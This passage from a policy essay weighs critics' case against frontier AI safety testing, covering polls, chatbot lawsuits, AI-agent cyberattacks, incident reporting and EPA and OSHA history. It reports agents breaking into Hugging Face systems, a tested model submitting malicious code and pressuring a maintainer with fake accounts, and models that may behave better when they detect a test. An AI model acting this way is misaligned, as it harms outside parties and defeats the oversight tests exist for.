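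| Poll | Answers on offer | Slower, or "too fast" | Faster, or "too slow" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 2025 | Slow and right, or fast with mistakes | 77% | 23% | None offered |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64% | 8% | 27% about right |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63% | 2% | 19% about right, 16% not sure |
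| Verasight, January 2024 | A scale between two stated arguments | 47% | 24% | 29% took neither side |
| Public First, early poll | Slow down, same pace, accelerate | 33% | 11% | 39% same pace |

Opinion also changed over these years, so wording doesn't explain the whole range of results. The Pew and AP-NORC polls are the fairest comparison, because they were seven months apart and asked nearly the same thing. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions. Offering that answer seems to reduce the shares who choose "about right" and "too slowly" but hardly affects the share who think AI is moving too fast. The majority who think so are therefore probably not people with no opinion who felt obliged to give one.

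The other common fault is to leave out the drawbacks. Gallup and Quinnipiac did mention one, slower development, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would see that as a benefit. A harder question would ask people to give up something they value, such as America's lead over other countries, which 79% of Gallup's respondents thought important. Support can also fall a lot when a question names a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. It found that 37% would support a new one in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Support for safety testing might hold up better, since a few very rich companies would be the first to pay, but we can't tell from questions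 that don't mention the cost.

The way a pollster finds respondents can also distort the results. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up to answer, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Many AI polls use volunteer panels, including those of YouGov (2026). In YouGov's polls, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, 12 points more than in AP-NORC's poll.

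### Which harms people worry about

In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% that inequality would grow, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Extinction ranked last among the dangers. Hacking is one of the dangers that frontier tests check for, and the June 2026 plans from OpenAI and from Anthropic's chief executive both cover it. The public's main worries therefore overlap with the proposed tests more than the critics suggest.

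Nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey that Semafor describes. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was a line of self-driving lorries running up and down the interstate all day and night. Safety testing wouldn't address that fear, because a lorry that drives itself perfectly would pass. Some of the people who tell pollsters they want more AI regulation must want protection from job losses, so a general question about regulation can't measure demand for testing.

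Across five countries, 69% of parents worry that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In the Politico poll, more people named higher electricity bills (29%) or blackouts (24%) as their biggest concern than named job losses (21%).

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Fear that AI will end humanity has begun to divide people politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. The trend elsewhere is less clear. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

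Experiments can test whether a worry leads to action, which ordinary polls can't. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so the last one doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act to prevent extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing took little effort, though more than answering a question, and the participants had just read about AI, which most voters have not.

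Emily Bender and other critics of the industry complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about how readers respond, but legislators have limited time, so a bill on one subject can still displace a bill on another.

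### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

The premise has the most support on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to name in their own words the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration. AI did not reach 4%, the lowest share listed. On election day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

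Congressional staff seem aware that AI is a low priority for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior staff in April and found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected inflation to be. The legislators they advise have little reason to fear losing their seats over frontier AI testing.

But AI is moving up the list. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll that Gizmodo covered, yet it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue and had passed guns, climate change and abortion. By November, data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The way each pollster asked helps explain why that figure differs so much from Pew's. A voter who doesn't think of AI unprompted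 may well call data centres a major factor when asked about them, and can say the same of several other issues.

It is harder to show that AI changed votes. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but many may have intended to anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre nearby, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue may have changed some votes, but the exit polls can't show how many.

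Voters who care about AI also lack an obvious party to vote for. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, a far higher share than for any of the other 11 issues Pew asked about. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. That question combined regulation with job protection, and respondents gave up nothing by calling a plan important, so it is weak evidence that either issue would decide a vote.

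### Distrust of companies and of government

Most Americans don't trust the people who build AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had little. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, the companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

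The public has little more confidence in government. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still prefer that to no regulation. These two views might also explain why so many of Gallup's respondents wanted independent experts to do the testing.

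Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that distrust blocks action. He writes that most people agree AI needs oversight, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from it. He points to Anthropic, whose leaders warn that AI could destroy humanity while they prepare to sell shares in the company, and to the evaluators' ties to the laboratories. In September, for instance, the investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals would also benefit Anthropic's business.

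Olson's evidence, however, comes mostly from investors, rival businesses and administration officials, who have interests of their own. Among the public, distrust seems to go with support for rules. In one Quinnipiac poll, three-quarters of people had little or no trust in AI leaders, and 86% wanted independent safety standards. A Utah science teacher, complaining that President Trump would not regulate AI companies, told the Associated Press that he was letting them do "whatever they want." Distrust may well delay a law by making it harder to agree on who should run the tests, but such a delay wouldn't mean the public doesn't want one.

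### Campaigns, petitions and the political agenda

Organised public demand for frontier safety rules exists, but it is small. More than a thousand executives and experts signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a Financial Times column from spring 2026, observes that their appeal never became an electoral issue anywhere. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Support extends beyond researchers and donors, since a youth group and a trade union council backed California's SB 1047. Still, the column's claim that voters weren't pushing politicians to take on AI fairly described frontier safety at the time.

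Opposition to data centres shows that the public can organise about AI without the companies' help and against their interests. By early 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, and in 2025 local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction. One small-town petition in Pennsylvania gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. These campaigners object mainly to noise, water use and electricity bills, so their campaigns shouldn't count as support for pre-release testing.

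Since then some politicians have also called for testing. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's call in September for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime". Polls can't show whether he was responding to voters, to the summer's cyberattacks or to the companies' warnings.

The critics are probably right that the general public did not put frontier testing on the agenda. Scholars, governments, campaigners and companies were mostly responsible. But the same is true of much American policy. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared preferences on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the government later did. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect, while those of business groups and the wealthy had a substantial one. If that holds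 for AI, the companies' plans would have reached Congress ahead of the public's wishes whether or not the public wanted testing.

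## Incidents and tests as evidence of harm from AI

The critics' third premise, that the risks of AI are hypothetical, is harder to defend at the end of 2026 than it was in 2023. Families have since filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and injuries, and cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the United States report that attackers are using AI agents against governments and companies. But much of the harm so far is outside the scope of frontier tests, and there are no known victims of the gravest dangers they cover, biological weapons and loss of control.

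### What each kind of evidence can prove

The evidence comes in three grades. In the strongest cases, someone died, fell ill, or lost money or data. If AI helped cause that harm, the case refutes the premise for that harm. So many people use AI that the victim's or attacker's use of it at the time doesn't establish that it contributed.

A failure in use that caused no known harm is weaker evidence than one that did. An agent might break into a computer without permission but damage nothing. This proves that the behaviour happens outside a laboratory, but not how much damage the next case would do. Reporting systems in medicine and transport collect near misses as well as accidents, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a Stanford paper on AI incident reporting by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues.

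The weakest grade of evidence is dangerous behaviour or ability seen only in tests. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, or that it will do it under the tester's conditions, but not that anyone will misuse the ability or that ordinary safeguards would fail to stop them.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

One San Francisco judge is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits that largely accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, sued after his 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophical conversations and, when the boy wrote about ending his life, neither stopped the conversation nor alerted emergency services. CBS News'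 *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's similar claim about her daughter.

The coordinated suits were still pending on 1 December. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would require the families to prove that the company was careless. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

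The deaths are documented, but how much the chatbot contributed to them is not settled, and counting cases can't settle it. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have used a chatbot shortly before. The conversations are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote and when. The families also don't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, because under California law a defendant's conduct generally only has to be a substantial factor in the harm.

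Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which causation is easier to check. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors know that stopping such a drug can be fatal, so causation depends largely on whether the chatbot wrote the schedule and whether she followed it. The causal link is weaker when another person chose to commit a crime. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

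States have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite chatbots that encouraged violence, suicide or delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. To win on the main charge, a state mostly has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, which is easier than proving that a conversation caused a particular death. A win for the states would therefore be weaker evidence of harm than a win for the families.

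### Cyberattacks with AI agents

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the attackers rely on "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run a series of hacking tools with little supervision. Developers originally built these frameworks for teams that test an organisation's defences with its permission. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, says some of the attacks the NCSC has seen caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

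The NCSC says the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit old weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. AI therefore makes the attacks faster and probably more numerous, but it did not create the weaknesses that let them succeed.

On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, however, the NCSC said the rise in attacks had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different things, or investigators may have needed several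 weeks to recognise a pattern.

The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that attackers had used such tools since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world. The tools automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in network traffic or files, which helps investigators identify it. But outsiders can't check the FBI's overall claim. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the FBI didn't identify the agencies attacked or announce any arrests, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks.

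ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. As a rough measure of how far Artex has spread, it reports that a search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried the tool after 8 October, but nine-tenths of the panels were first seen after that date. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

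The data from Japan are better, but their link to AI is weaker. According to figures from the country's privacy regulator in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. That is about 52 reports a day, five times September's rate. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because many people appear in it more than once.

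The sources disagree about AI's part in the October rise. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*, from about two weeks earlier, mentions only the possible use of Chinese-developed AI, and Xinhua doesn't mention AI at all. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to another possible contributor. One break-in at a contractor can expose the data of many clients, and if each files a report, a single attack looks like many. The rise coincides with the one that British and American agencies describe, but that is weak evidence of a common cause.

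### Failures with no known harm

In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other industrial equipment. "This is not a theoretical risk", the agencies wrote in their advisory. However, the activity quoted by Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, consisted of reconnaissance and preparation, and the agencies said that injuries and broken equipment could follow.

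Two tests in July 2026 had effects outside the test environment. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case is hard to classify because an unauthorised break-in is arguably a harm in itself, even if the agents damage nothing. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

The other was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

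This proves that the model would attack a real target in those conditions, but not how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour, since the model normally runs with its safeguards on. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be limited to tests.

Anthropic reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups had used its models in designing bombs and pathogens. This report also belongs in this grade, unless investigators connect one of those designs to an attack.

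### Abilities seen in tests

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that Amodei cites as evidence that the risks have arrived, influenced governments more through its capabilities than through any damage. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, cited the model in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, which told organisations that frontier AI looked set to change the threats they face considerably. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years, according to the security news site The Record. The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) went further, jointly warning leaders to "act now", according to USSC's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*.

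In June, the Five Eyes issued an alert that gave a timeline of months for attacks using AI, and attacks using AI agents did begin to rise within about three months. But the attacks described so far have been less severe than the "devastating" ones the agencies feared. In Britain, they exploited familiar weaknesses rather than the newly discovered flaws that worried governments most.

Some evidence of this ability comes from outside the laboratory. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that large technology suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These flaws were in software that people use, which is evidence a staged test can't provide. Finding them also helps defenders who install the updates before an attacker exploits the flaws.

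Tests continue to show rapid progress in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. The range contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) by telling every organisation to reassess its risk, and it wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours. However, a mock network can be easier to attack than a real one, where staff may be watching for intruders.

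The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. Those results do not show that the models would give such help. A model may explain a laboratory procedure well and still leave a novice without the materials or practical skill to carry it out. Testing this directly would mean letting people try to make a weapon, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as harmless laboratory tasks.

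The same experts concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The experts disagreed about how likely a future loss of control was. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. In the later incidents of July 2026, models did things that nobody had asked for, but this falls well short of people being unable to stop a system.

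### Which harms the proposed tests would cover

The plans that OpenAI and Amodei published in June 2026 call for testing for a few catastrophic risks. The table compares these risks with the harms for which there is evidence.

| Harm or risk | Strongest evidence | Has anyone shown that AI was a cause? | Covered by the June plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after chatbot conversations | Harm occurred | Alleged in pending lawsuits | No |
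| Cyberattack | Harm occurred | Yes for speed, according to the NCSC; uncertain in Japan | Yes |
| Fraud | Harm occurred | For some of the losses | No |
| Wrong or biased automated decisions | Harm occurred | Yes, in studies of particular systems | No |
| Biological weapons | Attempts reported by Anthropic; tests | No known attack | Yes |
| Loss of control | Agents attacked real targets during tests | No known injury | Yes |

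Cyberattack is the only harm in the table that has already occurred and that the plans would test for. Tests of frontier models would still miss many of the attacks. The NCSC says attackers use cheap open models or buy illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tests would cover a leading company's model that criminals resell access to, but not an open model below the computing threshold.

The harms from automated decisions are older than those attributed to frontier models. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. The paper contrasted these risks with the common, concrete harms of simpler tools that score or classify people. A 2021 study found that a tool used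 by hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Another tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it had learned from past spending on patients' care. Toronto used a model to predict bacteria levels at its beaches, which stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

None of these tools was a frontier model, so a regime with a high computing threshold would exclude them all. This supports Emily Bender's complaint about neglected harms. But the models involved in chatbot deaths may well be large enough for the tests. Developers could check how a model responds to a suicidal teenager before they release it, but the June plans don't include such a check.

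Even in dollars, the harm from AI-assisted fraud is uncertain. In 2025 Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams, and the FBI confirmed that $632 million of that involved AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The article infers that most victims fail to recognise AI when criminals use it. That may be true, and the FBI says its figures could be too low, but the AI share would also be small if most scammers did not use AI.

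### How much of the evidence comes from the companies

Often only AI companies can see how people misuse their models, because they hold the records of users' questions and the models' answers. In December 2025, the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies described AI-assisted hacking by governments, and most of its examples came from developers (FDD, 2025). Anthropic had revealed that Chinese hackers tricked Claude into helping attack American companies, and OpenAI and Microsoft had issued similar warnings. The only example from another source was a warning about Russia from Ukraine's cybersecurity agency.

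The evidence on biological weapons depended even more heavily on the companies. Amodei's warnings to the Senate in 2023 drew on Anthropic's internal studies with outside experts, and Gailmard and colleagues note that the company had not published the supporting evidence. They also show how hard it would have been for the government to check his claims. The American institute responsible for testing AI had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while a single investment by Amazon in Anthropic was worth $4 billion.

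A company's report that its model is dangerous can also serve to advertise the model's capabilities. OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face break-in are more credible because they could cost the company money. The states suing OpenAI quote those statements against it.

The critics can no longer say that the evidence on cyberattacks comes only from companies with something to sell. The NCSC based its findings on reports from the organisations attacked, and the American agencies have responded to incidents themselves. The chatbot lawsuits also come from outside the industry, though plaintiffs and their lawyers have interests too. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced its October suits in a press release that gives only the families' side.

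### Incident reporting

Better records could settle some of these disputes. Gailmard and colleagues propose an adverse event system, in which developers and users report harmful or unexpected events to the government in a standard form. Drug and aviation regulators have long used such systems. The researchers argue that many of AI's dangers depend on how people use a model, so tests before release will miss some of them. A reporting system has to specify which events count, who must report them, what they must report and how soon, who sees the reports, and what happens to a company that doesn't report.

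The new state laws cover only part of this. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

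A death after a long conversation with a chatbot would probably not meet that definition, because nobody would have lost control of the model and the harm would not be on a catastrophic scale. A break-in by a runaway agent would count as loss of control only if someone was hurt. Most of the incidents in this section could therefore happen again without any developer having to report them. The public will also learn little about individual cases, because the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

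Public databases are broader but less reliable. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects cases mainly from news coverage and combines several articles about one event into a single entry. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 of its incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI may have done more harm that year, but people may also have used it more or journalists paid it more attention. A fatal crash and a fake video of a politician may each count as one incident, and harm that no reporter hears about doesn't appear. The database also doesn't record how often people used AI without incident, so its count can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

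A legal duty to report doesn't remove these problems. Japan's breach figures come from a regulator, but they leave out financial and telecommunications firms and can't by themselves show whether AI was involved. Evidence can also take months to emerge. Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and their lawsuit did not appear until nearly six months after his death.

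Companies have little reason to volunteer bad news that a plaintiff could use against them. But Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting rules produce many poor reports that hide the serious ones. They recommend mandatory reports for a short list of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. The state laws roughly follow their advice on mandatory reports but limit these to catastrophic risks. If the laws also covered deaths and serious injuries after ordinary use, regulators would have a record of the harms now reaching the courts.

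## How EPA and OSHA rules came to be made

The critics' fourth premise is that safety rules that worked, such as those of EPA and OSHA, were responses to documented harm. This is a fair description of the laws Congress passed in 1970, which followed decades of deaths from accidents and polluted air, but less so of the agencies' own rules. Once a law requires officials to protect workers from toxic gases, someone has to set a limit for each gas. Evidence from deaths seldom settles what that limit should be, because most of the deaths follow exposure far above the levels in dispute.

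### Smog, an oil spill and a burning river

In late October 1948 a layer of warm air trapped the fumes from a zinc works and a steel mill over Donora, Pennsylvania. Twenty people died within days and about 6,000, close to half the town, fell ill. The US Steel subsidiary that ran both plants called the smog an act of God. Congress did not fund research into air pollution until 1955, and the Clean Air Act of 1963 gave federal officials limited powers but left most of the work to the states.

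Two events in 1969 made pollution a national issue. In January a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, spilling about three million gallons of crude oil and killing thousands of seabirds. In June an oil slick caught fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland. That fire lasted less than half an hour, killed nobody and did about $50,000 of damage. The river had burned about a dozen times before, and a fire in 1912 had killed five people. The 1912 fire did not lead to a law, which suggests that documented harm was not enough by itself. By 1969 the public was less willing to put up with pollution.

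About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, a show of organised demand that frontier AI testing has never had. President Nixon created EPA that year by merging existing federal offices, and on 31 December he signed a much stronger Clean Air Act. The Senate had passed its version 73 to 0. The act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, although nobody yet had the technology to do it. Carmakers fought the requirement, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that it could stop car production.

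### The carmakers and a single federal standard

A few years earlier, the same carmakers had dropped their resistance to federal regulation because they preferred one national standard to many state ones. California began to require emission controls on new cars in the mid-1960s, and other states were considering their own. Congress authorised federal emission limits in 1965. Two years later, with the industry's support, it barred states from setting their own limits for new cars. The industry wanted the ban to cover California too, but the state's congressional delegation won an exception that still exists.

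In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that carmakers had sought federal regulation to protect themselves from stricter and inconsistent state laws. OpenAI has similarly asked for federal preemption and offered to accept federal requirements in exchange. Part of EPA's authority over cars comes from a law the industry wanted, so it is too simple to say that the public demanded the older rules while companies demand the AI rules.

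But within three years Congress had used its authority over emissions to demand the 90% cut, so the carmakers did not get the lenient regulator they might have hoped for. A company that asks for a federal rule can't be sure what a later Congress will do with it. The carmakers' bargain also replaced state limits with federal ones, whereas the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would have put no federal limits in their place.

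The carmakers' cooperation suggests a risk in the AI companies' proposed antitrust waiver. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had used an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to avoid competing over it, and that this had delayed its use. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Sharing safety research can help everyone, but it can also remove a company's reason to move faster than its rivals.

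### Deaths at work

When President Johnson asked Congress for a job safety law in January 1968, workplace accidents were killing more than 14,000 Americans a year and injuring 2.2 million. According to *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, by the Labor Department's historian, MacLaury, the deaths of uranium miners had broken a deadlock within the government. The Atomic Energy Commission had found dangerously high radiation in the mines in 1947. Twenty years later, almost a hundred miners had died of lung cancer, and officials expected up to a thousand more deaths. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury, 1998) calls the episode the catalyst for the national law. An explosion that killed 78 men at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, in November 1968 led to a separate law for coal mines.

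The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, supported Johnson's bill. The US Chamber of Commerce led industry's opposition because the bill gave the Labor Secretary power to both set and enforce standards. Industry also accused the Labor Department of deception for publishing gory accident photographs, many of them 20 to 30 years old. The bill died without a vote.

President Nixon proposed a weaker bill in 1969. A five-member board would have set the standards, and only wilful, flagrant violators would have faced penalties. The Chamber switched sides and supported it, partly because business had accepted that some law was inevitable. The R Street Institute suggests that AI companies have a similar defensive motive. The unions opposed Nixon's bill, and the final act was closer to what they wanted. It let the Labor Secretary set standards and had a separate commission hear appeals.

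To get the Occupational Safety and Health Act passed, negotiators removed the Labor Secretary's power to close a plant when workers were in imminent danger. Amodei's June 2026 plan would let the government block an AI model's release, which is a stronger power than Congress gave the Labor Secretary over factories. Opponents of the plan could reasonably cite OSHA as a precedent for weaker powers.

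Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, doubts that the death toll explains the law. Accidents killed about 20,000 workers a year in the 1920s without leading to such a law, and the death rate fell from 21 to 19 per 100,000 workers between 1960 and 1967. Polls also showed little public demand, as too few people mentioned working conditions at any time in the 1960s for Gallup to report the issue. *The New York Times* ran only seven articles on the subject in 1967, then 53 in 1968, after Labor Department lawyers had drafted the bill. Even union leaders showed little interest at first.

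Donnelly credits OSHA's founding law to ordinary workers who went on strike without their unions' approval, at a time when both parties needed their votes. In 1965, more than 17,000 miners walked out after an employer fired five men for refusing to work in conditions they thought unsafe. His evidence that the strikes influenced the law is mostly circumstantial, and by his own figures safety accounted for no more than 1.6% of strikes in any year of the decade. But he has good evidence that public demand for the law was not strong, which is a problem for the critics. If a law's purpose is clear only when the law ranks high in the polls, OSHA's founding law fails that test as badly as an AI testing law does. However, the miners gave up wages to protest against dangers they faced themselves, and few people have made a comparable sacrifice for frontier AI rules.

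### Vinyl chloride

OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is probably the critics' best example, because workers had died and a doctor had identified the cause. John Creech, the physician at a B. F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, realised that three of its workers had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck no more than 20 to 30 people a year. Goodrich told federal health officials in January 1974. Other companies then looked for cases among their own workers, and the count reached 13 deaths.

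OSHA acted quickly. In April it cut the permitted level in workplace air from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50, and in October it issued a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. Manufacturers sued and lost. The federal appeals court's judgment, the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), records how much the industry had known before the deaths came to light:

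- In 1949 a Soviet study found liver damage in 15 of 45 vinyl chloride workers.
- In 1958 and 1959 scientists at Dow Chemical found liver abnormalities in animals breathing 100 ppm. Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry kept to 500.
- In 1970 an Italian researcher, P. L. Viola, reported cancers in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm.
- By January 1973 manufacturers had learned of European experiments that produced tumours in rats at 250 ppm. They kept the results confidential and did not tell the government's research institute until July.

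The judges called this "a course of continued procrastination". It matters for the premise because harm is documented only when someone with access to the evidence looks for it and reports it. For years manufacturers were best placed to do so, much as AI developers now hold most of the records of how people misuse their models.

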